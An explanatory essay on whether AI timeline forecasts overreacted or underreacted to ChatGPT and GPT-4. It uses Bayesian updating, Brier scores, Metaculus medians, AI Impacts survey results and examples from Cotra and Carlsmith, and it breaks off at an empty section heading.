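# Did AI timeline forecasts overreact or underreact to ChatGPT?

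## What would it mean for a forecast to overreact or underreact?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Many researchers and amateur forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive. Many of them brought their dates forward, by years and sometimes by decades, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable language model, in March 2023. The term "chatbot shock" refers to both releases together, as news about AI. Did forecasters move their dates too far, not far enough, or about as far as they should have? The answer matters to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend and plan that work around such dates.

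OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview, built on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, months before the launch, and warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Demand for it was surprisingly high. According to an account that Willison (2023) posted, some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The company's president reported a million users within five days. Popularity is weak evidence about how capable a system is, though it may draw money and engineers into the field.

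GPT-4 was more direct evidence of ability. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that an earlier GPT model failed the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, scoring about 17% behind human candidates. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated version of the whole exam, and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 also scored 86.4% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The gains were uneven, and GPT-4 still ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

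### Reading a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Suppose that in early 2022 an invented forecaster, Ana, held this one for AGI:

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 30% |
| 2035–2039 | 12% | 42% |
| 2040–2044 | 8% | 50% |
| 2045–2059 | 20% | 70% |
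| 2060–2099 | 15% | 85% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 15% | 100% |

Ana gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2044, so that is her median date. She gives it a 42% chance of arriving before 2040, which is her threshold probability for that year.

The same revision can look large when measured by the median date and modest when measured by the threshold probability. If GPT-4 leads Ana to move eight percentage points from 2045–2059 to 2035–2039, her threshold probability rises from 42% to 50%, and her median date falls by five years, to the end of 2039. The median jumps because her original forecast put so little probability on the years just before it. If a headline reports only that a forecaster "cut five years," readers therefore learn little about how much probability moved.

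People also get confused when they compare different summaries of a distribution. Ana's most likely five-year span is 2030–2034, a decade before her median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario of very rapid AI progress around their most likely year, and afterwards added a note that their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers then compared that most likely year with a newer median, as the forecasters complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, so part of the apparent delay came from the change of statistic.

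Forecast dates also depend on the definition of AGI. Metaculus, a public site that combines its users' probability forecasts, has separate questions on when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will arrive. In a 2026 snapshot, the median dates were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, more than three years apart.

### What the evidence warranted

In *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, De Bondt and Thaler (1985) pointed out that the word "overreaction" implies a comparison with some appropriate reaction. For revising probabilities, their standard was Bayes' rule, the formula for combining prior beliefs with new evidence. A forecast overreacts, then, if it moves further than the evidence available at the time warrants. It underreacts if it moves in the right direction but less far than that evidence warrants.

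Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The bracketed ratio is the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the evidence. Say that one experimental drug in five works, and that a trial comes out positive three times as often for a drug that works as for one that does not. After a positive trial:

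- Old odds: 20% against 80%, or 1 to 4.
- New odds: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

An analyst who jumps to 60% has overreacted, since odds of 3 to 2 would require a trial result six times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. One who stops at 27% has underreacted, treating the result as only one and a half times as likely. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) distinguishes overweighting a new signal from underweighting the prior, the belief a person held beforehand. An analyst who reads the trial correctly but forgets that most drugs fail, and so starts from even odds, also overreacts and ends at 75%. The equivalent for AI would be a forecaster so struck by a chatbot that they drop all their earlier reasons for expecting slow progress.

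The drug example also shows why outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a single update. Moving to 43% was correct, yet 57% of drugs with that trial result still fail. If the drug fails, the analyst who ignored the trial and stayed at 20% seems to have had the best judgement, and if it works, the analyst who raised their estimate the most does. Similarly, the arrival of AGI in 2030 or 2060 would not be enough to tell us whether forecasters who moved to 2030 in March 2023 had updated correctly.

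Later corrections to the evidence raise a similar problem. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4's bar exam result at the 68th percentile of July candidates and only the 45th among qualified attorneys. Forecasters who read OpenAI's report on the day it came out did not have that reanalysis, but they could see that the exam was a simulation and the percentile an estimate, so it was reasonable even then to discount the result somewhat.

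### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters can earn a reputation from many questions that they couldn't earn from one. They are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Brier (1950) compared stated probabilities with how often it rained for 85 forecasts. It rained about half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, so they were badly overconfident at that end of the scale.

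Brier's paper also introduced what is now called the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the error is 0.3 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, and the squares add up to 0.18. Averaged over many forecasts, the score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time. Many later studies of yes-or-no questions count only one of the two errors, which halves the scale. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score on either version. On the original scale, someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so and 0.60 by claiming rain is certain.

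Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42, where lower is better. The forecasts in the example, which separated likely rain from unlikely rain, scored 0.19.

None of this helps with a question that has no answer yet. Ana's 42% forecast for AGI before 2040 can't be given a Brier score until AGI arrives or 2040 begins. Even then, she can't tell from one outcome whether the events she calls 42% likely happen 42% of the time.

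### Beliefs about future beliefs

Bayes' rule has a consequence that people can check without knowing the right answer. Under the martingale property, a rational forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate it with someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads:

- Before the first toss: 25%.
- After it: 50% if the coin lands heads, 0% if tails, and the average of those is 25%.

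A forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance today, and expects to give it 35% on average after the next big model release, should give it 35% already. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* makes the same point about evidence: anyone who expects some evidence for a belief must also expect some against it, and the two expected shifts must balance.

Upward and downward revisions need not be equally likely, however. Suppose a politician will win unless she commits a gaffe, and the risk of one is 10% on each of the two days left. Her chance of winning is 81%. Tomorrow it will be 90% if the day passes without a gaffe and zero otherwise. The average is still 81%, but an observer has a 90% chance of revising upward. So a long run of revisions in one direction does not prove that a forecaster is underreacting. Each year without AGI, by contrast, leaves less time before 2040, so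 the probability of AGI by 2040 should fall slightly unless other news raises it.

### Five checks on the shift

With no date for AGI to score against, the evidence on the chatbot shock has to be indirect.

One way to judge a forecast update is to compare it with what the releases revealed. A forecaster can ask how much more likely GPT-4's results were in a world where AGI comes soon than in one where it comes late, and that ratio determines the size of the correct update. The answer depends heavily on what the forecaster already expected. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, so the loss did not surprise the company. This method can establish the direction of a reasonable update and rule out extreme ones, but it cannot produce one correct number because well-informed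 people disagree about what a bar exam score implies for AGI.

Research on how people usually react to news offers a starting guess about which error is likely. De Bondt and Thaler summarised experiments in which people gave too much weight to recent information and too little to base rates, the general frequencies they should have started from. However, *Belief updating*, a University of Bonn course page, introduces findings that the same person can overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Applying these findings to ChatGPT requires first deciding whether its release was a weak or a strong signal, which psychological research cannot establish. An average tendency also cannot show what any particular forecaster did.

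Researchers can also ask whether the forecasts were internally consistent. The martingale property limits how much a rational person's probabilities should move, on average, before they settle, so researchers can test for excess movement without knowing the right probability. The test works on threshold probabilities, but not on a bare series of expected values, such as expected dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any such series could be rational for someone whose range of possible outcomes was wide enough. A single large jump is weak evidence of inconsistency, and a consistent forecaster can still be wrong about AI.

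Some AI forecasts can already be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. It found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, expected slower progress than occurred on most questions, and that AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. If forecasters were still underestimating progress after ChatGPT's release, it is harder to believe that ChatGPT had made them overreact, at least about near-term abilities. This is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts. Someone may expect AGI late because they expect slow gains on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), or because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress toward AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* draws this distinction between two well-known forecasters.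 A surprising benchmark result is evidence against the first view but has little bearing on the second.

Finally, we can look at how forecasters later revised their dates. De Bondt and Thaler reasoned that if share prices overshoot, they should later move back, and move back further after larger swings. Similarly, if forecasters overreacted in 2023, their dates should tend to have moved later again; if they underreacted, the dates should have kept moving earlier. But later changes can have other causes. *Measuring Abnormal Performance* (1991) describes an objection to the share-price evidence. When a company's shares collapse, its debt rises relative to its value, which makes the shares riskier. Investors then demand a higher return, so the rebound may be compensation for risk. AI forecasts can likewise change because of fresh news. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)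 judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They were responding to a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. This revision continues the movement of 2023, but it is evidence of underreaction in 2023 only to the extent that forecasters could have seen the acceleration coming.

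## How far did AI forecasts move, and when?

Between 2022 and 2023, forecasters moved their median dates for advanced AI earlier by between a few years and almost half a century. Much of the best-known shift, on Metaculus, came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Academic AI researchers seem to have revised their forecasts after Metaculus users did.

### What Metaculus users were forecasting

The easier of the two AGI questions, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020. As Metaculus worded it, a single software system must be able to:

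- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, at the level of a chatbot contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
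- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. This rule excludes systems that merely combine four specialised programs. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. It keeps the rule about unity but sets harder tests. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* that the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it. It also needs expert knowledge in many fields, high scores on difficult intelligence tests, and enough skill with robots to assemble a car from written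 instructions, so an AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot would fail.

### Most of the Metaculus fall came before ChatGPT

The Decoder reported that over one year, the median forecast date for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, and the date for weakly general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026. From these figures alone, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear to have brought the general AI forecast forward by about 26 years.

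The Decoder's article dates from around April 2023, so its comparison with a year earlier starts just before the steepest part of the fall. The article mentions what Microsoft researchers wrote about GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, and the futurist site Lifeboat (2023) had reposted it by 18 July. Its "year earlier" figure for the weak question, October 2042, must come from before the drop recorded in a blog post of 19 April 2022. That post, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), gave the question's median as 2033, and an update to the post changed it to 2029.

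Two other readings date from the middle of this period. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar recorded both medians on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Chris_Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, recorded them again on 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 came out.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
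| About April 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 19 April 2022 | 2033, then 2029 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | A little over 2 years away | About 10 years away |
| About April 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

About 17 of the 26 years came off the general forecast before ChatGPT, and about nine came off afterwards. For the weak question, about 14 of nearly 17 years had come off by the end of October 2022. On the general forecast, only the later nine-year drop could be an overreaction to ChatGPT by Metaculus users, and it also includes their response to all the other news that winter.

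The split looks more even if we measure the proportional fall in how long forecasters expected to wait for general AI. In April 2022, they expected to wait 35 years, until mid-2057. By the end of October the wait had halved to 17 or 18 years, and by the following April it had halved again to eight and a half. It isn't obvious which measure is better. A researcher planning a career may care more about the proportion of time lost than the number of years.

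*Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought?*, published in August 2022 by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed to a run of new models from early that year. Google's PaLM could explain jokes, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could produce pictures in a requested artistic style. The best score on a benchmark of hard high school mathematics problems rose from 7% to 50% in one year, a larger gain than professional forecasters had expected in five. Over about six months, the general median fell from 2055 to 2040.

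Some forum users dated the turn slightly earlier. In the comments under Chris_Leong's post, one reader noted that the dates in a plot of the general forecasts drifted later throughout 2021, then moved sharply earlier from about December. This puzzled the reader because the impressive models began to appear only in February. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to pick out a month, and suggested that researchers were by then noticing how much better language models did when they reasoned step by step. The turn therefore came around the start of 2022, but nobody has shown more precisely when.

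The same thread shows the risk of reading trends from such a plot. A straight line through the whole series implied that general AI would arrive in October 2025. When a commenter used only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the line implied 31 October 2023. In late 2026 the Metaculus question was still open, with a median forecast of April 2030.

### AI researchers moved between mid-2022 and late 2023

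The research group AI Impacts has asked similar questions of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the answers from 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August and had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October and had 2,778. The comparison is useful because the 2022 respondents could already have seen PaLM and DALL-E 2, but not ChatGPT.

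The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to disregard whether anyone would adopt the machines. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

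The resulting median fell by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. (AI Impacts originally published the 2022 figure as 2059, and later corrections to the data and code moved it to 2060.) Between 2016 and 2022, the median had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. So while Metaculus users were cutting their dates in the first half of 2022, the typical academic researcher was apparently still close to the 2016 view.

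The thirteen-year shift looks smaller as a change in probability. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. If the probability built up evenly between those dates, the chance by 2047 was about 33%. A year later, that chance was 50%. By Bayes' rule, moving from 33% to 50% is correct if the new evidence was twice as likely in a world where the machines arrive by 2047 as in one where they don't. The 10% date moved only from 2029 to 2027.

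Forecasts for specific tasks also moved less. The two surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The median dates for these tasks moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This is partly because most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, which left little room for a 13-year fall. But the contrast still suggests that respondents changed their minds more about the distance between such tasks and full human ability than about the tasks themselves.

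AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the 2023 answers were about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and lacked the instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Either difference may have contributed. The 2016 forecast was 2136, so 28 of the 48 years reversed an earlier shift to later dates.

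Even the format of the question had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the others gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023 the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second, so 2047 is not a very reliable date. The change since 2022 is more credible, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 2022 forecast of 37 years, which combined the two formats.

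The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, so the fall in the median could reflect a change in whom AI Impacts asked rather than a change in researchers' views. But in the journal version of the paper, from October 2025, Grace and colleagues reported that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, and that a fall this large was very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. That version includes no survey after 2023. A change in where respondents came from could also move the median a little, because people who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else.

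The cleanest way to measure how far forecasts moved is to ask the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did this in late 2019 with some of the researchers who had answered in 2016. Their median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, opposite to the later trend toward earlier dates, but the group was so small that the 14-year change could easily have been chance. No one seems to have surveyed the same people before and after ChatGPT's release.

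### Ajeya Cotra changed her forecast before the shock

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published an influential report in 2020. It used estimates of the human brain's computing power to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. At the time, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, and the median arrival date at about 2050.

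In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published on 3 August 2022, Cotra raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median to 2040. She calculated that the increase in probability implied a likelihood ratio of about three for her observations and further thinking since 2020.

Her most important reason was that she thought a less capable system would suffice. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since that would speed up everything else. She also found it more plausible that developers could train such a system on short tasks, which takes much less computing power than training on long ones. Finally, she had underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, which was nearly ten times what the report assumed.

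Cotra also listed surprisingly fast progress on some benchmarks, but she attributed most of the change to thinking and talking with people, and a smaller part to events in the world. She had concerns that pointed the other way, such as regulation and the difficulty of turning clever models into economic growth, but judged them weaker.

Cotra's ten-year revision is therefore poor evidence of how much the models of spring 2022 revealed, but it shows that a careful forecaster could reach a median of 2040 without seeing ChatGPT. She also acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. She had a motive to move too slowly because a large revision would make her earlier report look worse, and a motive to move too quickly because most of her friends expected AI to arrive soon.

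Others close to the field moved less. 80,000 Hours informally polled people it trusted on AI safety and estimated that their median dates had moved two to five years earlier. Several had not changed their dates at all. Many of those polled had already expected AI earlier than Metaculus users did, so part of the fall in the Metaculus forecast came from its users moving toward what this smaller group already believed.

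### How a group forecast can move when nobody learns anything

Group forecasts don't come with an explanation like the one Cotra gave for changing her mind, and they can move even when no individual member's forecast does.

Newcomers are one cause of movement in the group median. If five forecasters have median dates for AGI of 2040, 2045, 2055, 2060 and 2070, the group median is 2055. If four more people join who have expected AGI in 2035 for years, the group median falls to 2040. That drop of 15 years is as large as the one on Metaculus in 2022, even though nobody has changed their forecast. According to The Decoder, the number of people forecasting on the weak question had grown from about 20 to 747 by spring 2023. People who join an AGI question during a burst of excitement about AI are probably not a random sample.

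A forecast can depend as much on who is asked as on what has happened in the world. Hadshar reports that on the same day in October 2022, Metaculus users gave 2040 as the date for general AI, while superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 2060 on a question with similar tests.

How far the main Metaculus figure moves also depends on how the site combines forecasts, because the figure is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose three people entered 2055 a year ago and haven't returned, while two others have just changed their forecasts to 2040. A simple median is 2055. If recent forecasts count double, the 2040 forecasts outweigh the 2055 ones by four to three, and the median becomes 2040. This is an improvement if the three absent forecasters would also have moved had they logged in, but they may have read the same news and seen no reason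 to change. Metaculus has no way to distinguish forecasts that people have forgotten from those they still agree with, so the weighted median leans toward the people who reacted. Without the weighting, stale forecasts would hold the median back, and news from 2021 might not affect it until 2022 or later.

Metaculus also calculated an aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good track records. 80,000 Hours found that this aggregate fell by 11 years in 2022, instead of 15, so excitable newcomers do not account for most of the fall. The comparison can't rule out their influence completely, because forecasters with good records also come and go, and a good record on other topics may not carry over to AGI.

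Finally, forecasters may not be answering the question as written. The weak question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A chatbot trained on a large share of the public web has probably seen more than that, so someone who reads the question strictly should expect a later date than someone who is asking when AI will feel generally intelligent. The Turing test poses a similar problem, because a chatbot that openly says it is a machine will fail however clever it is. Forecasters who go by their general impression may change their forecasts a lot after an impressive release, even if it did little to bring AI closer to meeting the written criteria.

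The Metaculus forecasts seem inconsistent with each other. In March 2023 the two medians implied a gap of nearly eight years between weakly general and general AI. But a commenter under Chris_Leong's post pointed out that Metaculus users expected only 42.6 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. A superintelligence should be able to pass the tests for general AI, so it should not arrive before general AI does. Another commenter attributed the mismatch to differences in the criteria. Different people also answered each question, and the median of a gap need not equal the gap between two medians, but those explanations would have to account for a discrepancy of more than four years.

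One remedy is for a group to agree on its own short definition. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters, met on 21 January 2023 and defined AGI as a system that can pass a hostile Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. Hadshar lists the team's answers as a 31% chance that AGI would be developed by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. The table below omits these answers because a single set from after ChatGPT cannot show how far the team's forecasts moved. All dates in the table are medians.

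| Group | What they forecast | Before | After | When they made the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI: one system passes four tests | October 2042 | 2028 | About April 2022; 31 October 2022 |
| Metaculus users | The same | 2028 | January 2026 | 31 October 2022; about April 2023 |
| Metaculus users | General AI: harder tests, including robotics | Mid-2057 | 2040 | About April 2022; 31 October 2022 |
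| Metaculus users | The same | 2040 | October 2031 | 31 October 2022; about April 2023 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | High-level machine intelligence: machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | 2047 | June–August 2022; October 2023 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Full automation of labour: machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | June–August 2022; October 2023 |
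| Cotra | Transformative AI: impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution | About 2050 | 2040 | 2020; August 2022 |
| People polled by 80,000 Hours | Transformative AI | No date given | 2–5 years earlier | Before and during 2022, up to August |

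## How much should ChatGPT have changed a forecast?

ChatGPT should have changed forecasts much more for people who were new to language models than for people who already used them. Most of the ability that impressed the public in December 2022 had been available to software developers for months. GPT-4 was different because it could do things that no earlier public model could.

### What people could know before the release

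Researchers had known since at least 2020 that a language model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as developers add data, computing power and size. These scaling laws gave good reason to expect better language models, but they did not show which abilities would come with the smaller errors. MATH, a high school mathematics benchmark, was published in January 2021, and scores on it later jumped. At the time of publication, its creators thought accuracy was rising too slowly with model size for scale alone to bring much progress, according to a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI.

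In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing. Christopher Potts of Stanford tried to show his colleagues that GPT-3 was a "party trick" by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail, but had to admit that he couldn't. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on problems from his students' recent dissertations, and guessed that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He did not predict ChatGPT, but he felt prepared for it because he had already been through the experience with GPT-3.

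The model behind ChatGPT was not new either. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) draws on interviews with four of the people at OpenAI who made ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which connects models to other software. John Schulman, a cofounder, said ChatGPT's raw ability on standard benchmarks was not substantially different from that of the earlier models.

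However, AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before it launched ChatGPT, so a developer could have used the models for months without knowing that OpenAI considered them an update.

### What was new

ChatGPT was much easier to use. OpenAI had added conversations to the training data and used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. The company had used nearly the same method for an earlier model, InstructGPT, but had never offered it to the general public. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) identifies the conversational interface as the key innovation. The greater ease of use is modest evidence about AGI, since it suggests that existing models could do more than their users had gotten out of them.

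Public demand was a bigger surprise, even within OpenAI. In the account Willison posted, the launch was so low-key that many employees not directly involved did not notice it. Leike told Heaven three months later that the team still did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. But a surprising event is evidence about when AGI will arrive only if it is more likely under some arrival dates than others. A million users in five days would have been about as surprising whether AGI was coming in 2035 or in 2095, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, apart from the demand's effect on investment.

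Investment and competition could bring AGI closer, as well as being evidence about its timing. Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI, Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, argued with a critic about how much ChatGPT had sped up AGI, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to total AI investment of $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that increase of 2–5%. He estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because they expected this money to go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does.

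These are rough guesses, and another commenter thought the investment totals were inflated, which would make the $10 billion a larger share of the total. But even three times the critic's upper figure is less than a year, and the Metaculus median for general AI fell by about nine years that winter. Most of that fall must have come from what forecasters thought they had learned, not from any acceleration ChatGPT caused.

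Some of what forecasters learned from ChatGPT was about investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people's beliefs about language models had fallen behind reality, and that they would have caught up anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. Anyone who shared that view should have expected the investment too. But investors' rush into language models was new information to many people, including the experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Planned Obsolescence reports that in late 2022 both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million.

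GPT-4 also gave forecasters new information, this time about ability. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 had scored 44% in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the 89.8% that the test's creators considered expert level. The Planned Obsolescence post, written by a grantmaker, describes conversations with many researchers who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning even after seeing the free version of ChatGPT. A well-informed forecaster therefore had more reason to change their forecast in March 2023 than in December 2022.

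### An example with invented numbers

Ben has not followed AI, and he gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. He thinks that if AGI is coming by then, there was a 60% chance that something as good as ChatGPT would exist by the end of 2022. If AGI is not coming by then, he puts that chance at 30%. All of these numbers are invented, as are the ones that follow. When Ben sees ChatGPT, he should update like this:

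- Old odds: 20% against 80%, or 1 to 4.
- Likelihood ratio: 60% ÷ 30% = 2.
- New odds: 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

Clara started 2022 with the same beliefs as Ben, but she used GPT-3.5 through the API that spring. By December she already knew that a model this capable existed, so she learned from ChatGPT only that it was pleasant to talk to and extremely popular. Suppose those facts are 1.1 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. Likelihood ratios for successive pieces of evidence multiply, and the product of Clara's should be 2, the same as Ben's, so the ratio for GPT-3.5 must have been about 1.8. She should have moved from 20% to 31% in the spring and from 31% to 33% in December.

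If GPT-4's results were 1.5 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2040, both should move to 43% in March.

| | Start of 2022 | After GPT-3.5 | After ChatGPT | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (newcomer) | 20% | Did not see it | 33% | 43% |
| Clara (specialist) | 20% | 31% | 33% | 43% |

They end up in the same place, but the chatbot shock should move Ben by 23 percentage points and Clara by only 12.

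Ben's ratio of 2 is a judgement, and his updated forecast is sensitive to it. A ratio of 1.25 would raise his forecast to only 24%, and a ratio of 4 would raise it to 50%. People who think AGI will develop from language models should use a high ratio, because a good chatbot is then progress towards AGI, while those who think language models won't lead to AGI should use a ratio close to 1, however impressive they find the chatbot.

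### When the gut catches up with the head

Suppose instead that Clara used GPT-3.5 in the spring, left her forecast at 20%, and raised it to 33% when she first talked to ChatGPT in December. That jump is much larger than the new evidence in December warranted, but it brings her to the right number because she had underreacted in the spring.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes being surprised by progress he had expected. He knew about scaling laws and expected language models to improve quickly, but when he first tried one of the new models, he had a gut reaction as if he had just learned that the whole thing was real. He borrows a friend's phrase for recognising this state, "noticing your non-confusion". If an event feels surprising to someone whose explicit beliefs predicted it, their gut reaction probably didn't reflect information they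 already had, whereas true surprise reveals a mistake in their picture of the world.

His worked example is about the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, but the same reasoning applies to dates. Someone in 2023 thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". They guess that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But if they saw such a model, they would be frightened and say 50%. If that reaction would be sound, they should raise their probability to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% now, before the model comes out.

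Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%, which implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems exist. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

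The argument works only if people judge better up close than from a distance, and Carlsmith concedes that they sometimes don't. For example, someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then.

Chatbots give a specific reason for doubt. Julian Michael, another researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine, thought people had reacted more viscerally to GPT-3 than to BERT, a 2018 Google language model that had broken many benchmark records. He mentioned the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, which is people's tendency to see understanding in a program that produces language. If fluent text is enough to set off this reaction, people would have had it even if ChatGPT were no evidence about AGI.

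A sudden change in gut feeling therefore shows that a forecaster's intuition and reasoning disagreed, but not which was right. Forecasters can check whether ChatGPT justified a new forecast by asking which of its abilities they would have predicted wrongly the month before. If they can't name any, they learned little from the release, so either their old forecast or their new one was a mistake.

### Events that people saw coming

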